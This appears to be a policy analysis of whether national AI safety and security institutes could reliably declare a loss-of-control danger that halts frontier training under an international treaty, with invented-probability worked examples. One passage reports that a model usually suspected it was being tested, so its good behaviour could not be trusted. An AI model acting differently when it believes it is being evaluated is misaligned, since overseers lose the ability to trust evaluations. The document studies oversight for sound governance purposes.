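Barten's case for the institutes was that they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private AI companies. He did not discuss their independence from governments. He wrote before either renaming. The paper came out between the two, in March 2025, and uses the British institute's new name in its references without discussing the change. When Barten announced the paper in *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025), a reader pointed out that the United States had recently seemed less willing to bind itself to cooperation.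 Barten thanked the reader but did not answer the point.

He and his co-authors propose no way to catch a country that trains openly and keeps its own institute from declaring a risk. They gave much more thought to countries that cheat by training a forbidden model in secret, which they propose to catch with customs records, remote sensing, chip tracking and inspections.

### Four steps to a halt finding

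An institute can declare a real danger only if it has seen the model, looked for the risk, and concluded that the risk is present, and if it is free to say so. Recent events show how each step can fail.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British testers. A treaty could make such access compulsory, but Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. They want institutes to accept one another's results. The US center might then be the only institute to examine the leading American models closely, and the others would have to trust its results.

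Access to the model may not be enough either, because the evidence of recursive self-improvement is in a company's records of how it does research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors. An institute that tested only the finished model would not see such evidence, and one that did might be unable to show other governments its basis for declaring a risk that halts training.

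The second step depends on the institute's remit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick left loss of control out of the US center's six functions. Staff could still look for it under another heading, but nobody would have to explain why if they didn't. The British institute has three research strands on the subject and is much better placed to take this step.

Even a well-funded institute under no pressure would find it difficult to reach a conclusion. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected that the British institute was testing it, which makes the model's good behavior hard to trust. The institute would also need a standard for judging the model. Barten suggested allowing general AI if a developer could show that the risk of loss of control was below about 0.002% a year, a figure he took from nuclear reactors. The paper cites a goal of 0.01% for damage to a reactor's core, five times higher.

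Testing alone could not establish either number. If N years of operation pass without an accident, an observer can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/N. Showing with that confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.002% would take about 150,000 accident-free years. An institute would therefore have to rely on an argument about how the model works and what its safeguards would stop. Experts can disagree about such arguments in good faith, so a government that dislikes a finding could call it premature, perhaps correctly.

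Recursive self-improvement also has no agreed starting point. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development, in which companies already use AI heavily. Without an agreed starting point, a company could increase automation step by step without ever reaching an obvious moment for the institute to declare a risk that halts training.

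Scholefield and colleagues report a possible remedy from the researcher Luca Righetti, who wants tests designed to persuade policymakers. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, so a controlled trial of what novices could do with the model would be much harder to dismiss than a test of its knowledge. The equivalent for loss of control is less clear, since nobody can run a trial in which AI really escapes.

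The institute would need to be free to speak, and Trump administration officials reportedly told the US center in June 2026 to stop publishing test results. A treaty would require more openness than is needed now, because if the institute privately warned only its own government, the other signatories would not know that they had to act.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps combine. Suppose that a model is dangerous and that the institute has a 0.9 chance of seeing the model. If it does, it has a 0.8 chance of looking for the danger. If it looks, it has a 0.7 chance of concluding that the danger is there, and if it concludes that, a 0.5 chance of being free to say so. Multiplying the four gives a chance of about 0.25 that the institute declares the danger.

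Suppose a second institute has the same chances on the first three steps but a 0.9 chance of being free to speak. Its own chance of declaring the danger would be about 0.45. If a declaration by either institute is enough, the combined chance depends on how likely the two are to fail together.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that a real danger is declared |
|---|---|---|
| The first institute alone | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
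| The freer institute alone | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Either one, if they fail independently | 1 − (1 − 0.252) × (1 − 0.454) | 0.59 |
| Either one, if they share access and choice of tests | 0.72 × [1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.63)] | 0.55 |
| Either one, if they also share the conclusion | 0.504 × [1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.9)] | 0.48 |

In the fourth row, 0.72 is the chance that both institutes get the model and look for the danger, and 0.35 and 0.63 are the two institutes' chances of completing the last two steps. In the last row, the institutes succeed or fail together at every step before speaking, and the second institute adds almost nothing to what the freer one would achieve alone.

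The example shows that an institute can be fairly good at every step and still miss most dangers. Even if the first institute were completely free to speak, it would declare only about half of them, because the earlier steps would still sometimes fail. Its silence also offers little reassurance. If officials thought a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the institute never raised false alarms, its silence should lower their estimate only to about 7.7%.

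The calculation gives political freedom the lowest number, so it cannot show that this is the weakest step in reality. It also leaves out timing, and a correct declaration may be useless if it comes after a company has finished training. Testing several models in a row would give the institute more chances to declare a risk, but a standing order not to publish would block every declaration.

The numbers would also change as people reacted to reforms. Suppose Congress guaranteed the first institute's right to publish, raising its last number to 0.9, and officials responded by steering staff away from loss of control, cutting the chance that the institute looked for that risk from 0.8 to 0.4. The result would be about 0.23, slightly worse than before the reform. A duty to publish should therefore be paired with a duty to test.

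### Whether more institutes bring independence

The most optimistic figure in the example, 0.59, assumes that one institute's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. The institutes' international network is some evidence of how realistic that assumption is.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), the members described themselves as technical organizations that aimed to advance AI safety. Just over a year later, they removed "safety" from the network's name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, cite a draft document that explained the change as a "re-focus" of priorities.

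The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government confirmed the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* on 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. Ministers said the new name would help the science of testing keep pace with AI, and they linked public trust in AI to adoption and jobs.

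By then both the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The network's name change suggests that governments' priorities can shift together, which would make their institutes more likely to stay silent about the same risks. But it is weak evidence of what each institute would report. In July 2026, Singapore and Canada still had bodies called safety institutes, and no public document shows that the US government demanded the network's new name.

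Since then, the network has worked on evaluation methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance, which covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. Canada's institute also argued for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, except for details such as weapons data and jailbreaks. If evaluators worked this way, outsiders could more easily notice a missing test.

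Common methods make an institute more likely to believe another's halt finding, but they also give the institutes the same blind spots, as in the last row of the example. The network might still help a silenced institute if another member had tested the same model and could publish, but it has no announced power to declare a danger on its members' behalf. China, which the treaty would need, is not a member. According to the later paper, China has no official national safety institute, only five institutions that together do similar work, although Barten's article mentions a Chinese safety institute.

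### The skeptical argument

A skeptic can argue that these institutes would probably fail to declare a risk serious enough to halt training. Ministers and presidents decide their remits, which changed within months of a change in political priorities. A finding that halted training would damage a government more than anything the institutes have reported so far, so governments would press harder to prevent it.

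The claim about remits is correct for now, since no statute fixes either body's duties and the bills before Congress would only partly change that. The best reply is that the treaty would fix them, because a country that ratified it would probably have to pass a law giving its institute the powers the treaty requires, and could protect the institute in the same law. However, Scholefield and colleagues' recommendations don't cover who appoints or can dismiss an institute's director, or whether a minister can see a finding before other countries do. Negotiators would have to add these rules, which would require their own governments to give up control.

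The record also supports the claim about speed, though the evidence is stronger for the US. The US center had new functions less than five months after Trump took office. The UK renamed its institute three days after the Paris summit. Discussions of risk at the summit were "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* Organizations that wanted to present work on security threats did so in hotels around the city.

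But the new names may have helped the institutes survive. An administration that disliked the word "safety" could have closed the US center, which would then have had no chance to test models. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* points out that the White House still wanted the center to test frontier models and kept the United States in the international network. In Britain, research on loss of control grew. The survival argument is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody knows what would have happened under the old names. It also partly supports the skeptics, because an institute that survives by adapting to its government may adapt again when deciding whether to declare a risk that would halt training.

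Priorities can also turn back toward caution. Rachovitsa, who criticized Britain's turn away from AI safety in 2025, conceded that such changes may be temporary. In September 2026, heads of state issued a joint statement called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in *We must pressure AI companies*, which called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. By November, Britain's prime minister was asking the UK institute to publish its directors' warning. This shift could bring more warnings, but it doesn't make the institute more independent. If an institute warns only when its government is worried, outsiders learn mainly what the government thinks.

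The skeptic's claim about cost is a forecast, because neither institute has ever issued a halt finding, but it is a reasonable one. The directors' letter in November did not oblige anyone to stop anything, whereas a halt finding could stop work at very valuable companies. Salvaggio wrote that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public that month. A government would also resist an open-ended halt more than one with a clear way to end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that it remains unclear which conditions should decide when such limits are relaxed, and the provisions of the conditional treaty include no separate procedure for ending a pause.

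However, a treaty could reduce the disadvantage of stopping. A country that stops alone loses its lead, but it might keep that lead if its rivals stopped too. Some companies might even welcome a joint halt. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. This objection is strong against Barten's original version, under which every signatory stops, but much weaker against a pause of a single model, since the developer's rivals could carry on.

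Even if a finding that halts training would cost more than any before it, the pressure on the institute to withhold it would not necessarily rise in proportion, because the danger would also be greater and officials would face it like everyone else. An official who suppressed the finding would risk lasting blame, and staff would have strong reasons to leak it.

The turn toward security may also have given these institutes more influence. Ministers and presidents are used to acting quickly on security warnings, even at some expense. The June ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models came a day after Amazon's warning, even though it hurt an American company. A warning about "security" might therefore persuade officials who would ignore one about "safety". But the ban lasted only 18 days, and it did not require the government to give up its technological lead. Security officials also keep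 more secrets, so an institute's security role may prevent other countries from learning what it found.

The skeptic is right that a government would have more reason to interfere with a finding that would halt training than with earlier findings, and that existing rules do little to stop it. But the interference might not succeed, so the worked example should use a lower probability that an institute is free to speak, but not zero.

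Treaty drafters could also avoid relying on the institutes' judgment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes fixed limits on the computing power used in training, which countries would verify by tracking AI chips. These limits would apply even if a minister silenced an institute's testers. But a fixed limit can stop a harmless model and miss a dangerous one that needed less computing power, and Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI development could weaken their agreement. Somebody would have to revise the limits, and that decision would also attract political pressure.

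### Declaring a danger because it suits the government

An institute under political direction could also make the opposite mistake and declare a danger because doing so helps its government. The government could use a finding that training should halt to hold back a foreign rival or to punish a domestic company that had fallen out with the administration. Since its renaming, the US center has published separate evaluations only of Chinese models, so other countries would have reason to doubt a halt finding against a Chinese developer.

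A government can also exaggerate a warning without altering its text. The British directors hedged their November letter heavily. The next day, in a news release from the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and used this to argue for an international agreement. He may be right about the danger, but if his office had published only its own summary, readers could not have seen how uncertain the directors were.

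Rules that make it easier to declare real dangers usually also cause more false alarms. Suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous, and that each institute wrongly declares a danger in 5% of safe models. The table is based on these numbers, which are also invented, and on the assumption that the two institutes make their mistakes independently.

| Who must declare the danger | Real dangers declared | Safe models wrongly halted | Share of halts that are justified |
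|---|---|---|---|
| The first institute alone | 25% | 5% | 36% |
| The freer institute alone | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Either one | 59% | 9.75% | 40% |
| Both | 11% | 0.25% | 84% |

If either institute can halt training alone, the two catch the most dangers, but three in five halts are mistakes, and governments might stop obeying after a few mistaken halts. If both must agree, most halts are justified, but about eight in nine real dangers don't lead to a halt, and a government that controlled one institute could block every halt.

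A treaty could combine the two rules. One institute's finding could stop training for a few weeks, as a provisional order would under the FRONTIER Act. A longer halt could require a second institute, from another country, to examine the same model and agree. A politically convenient finding would then delay training by weeks rather than years. The second institute would need guaranteed access to the model.
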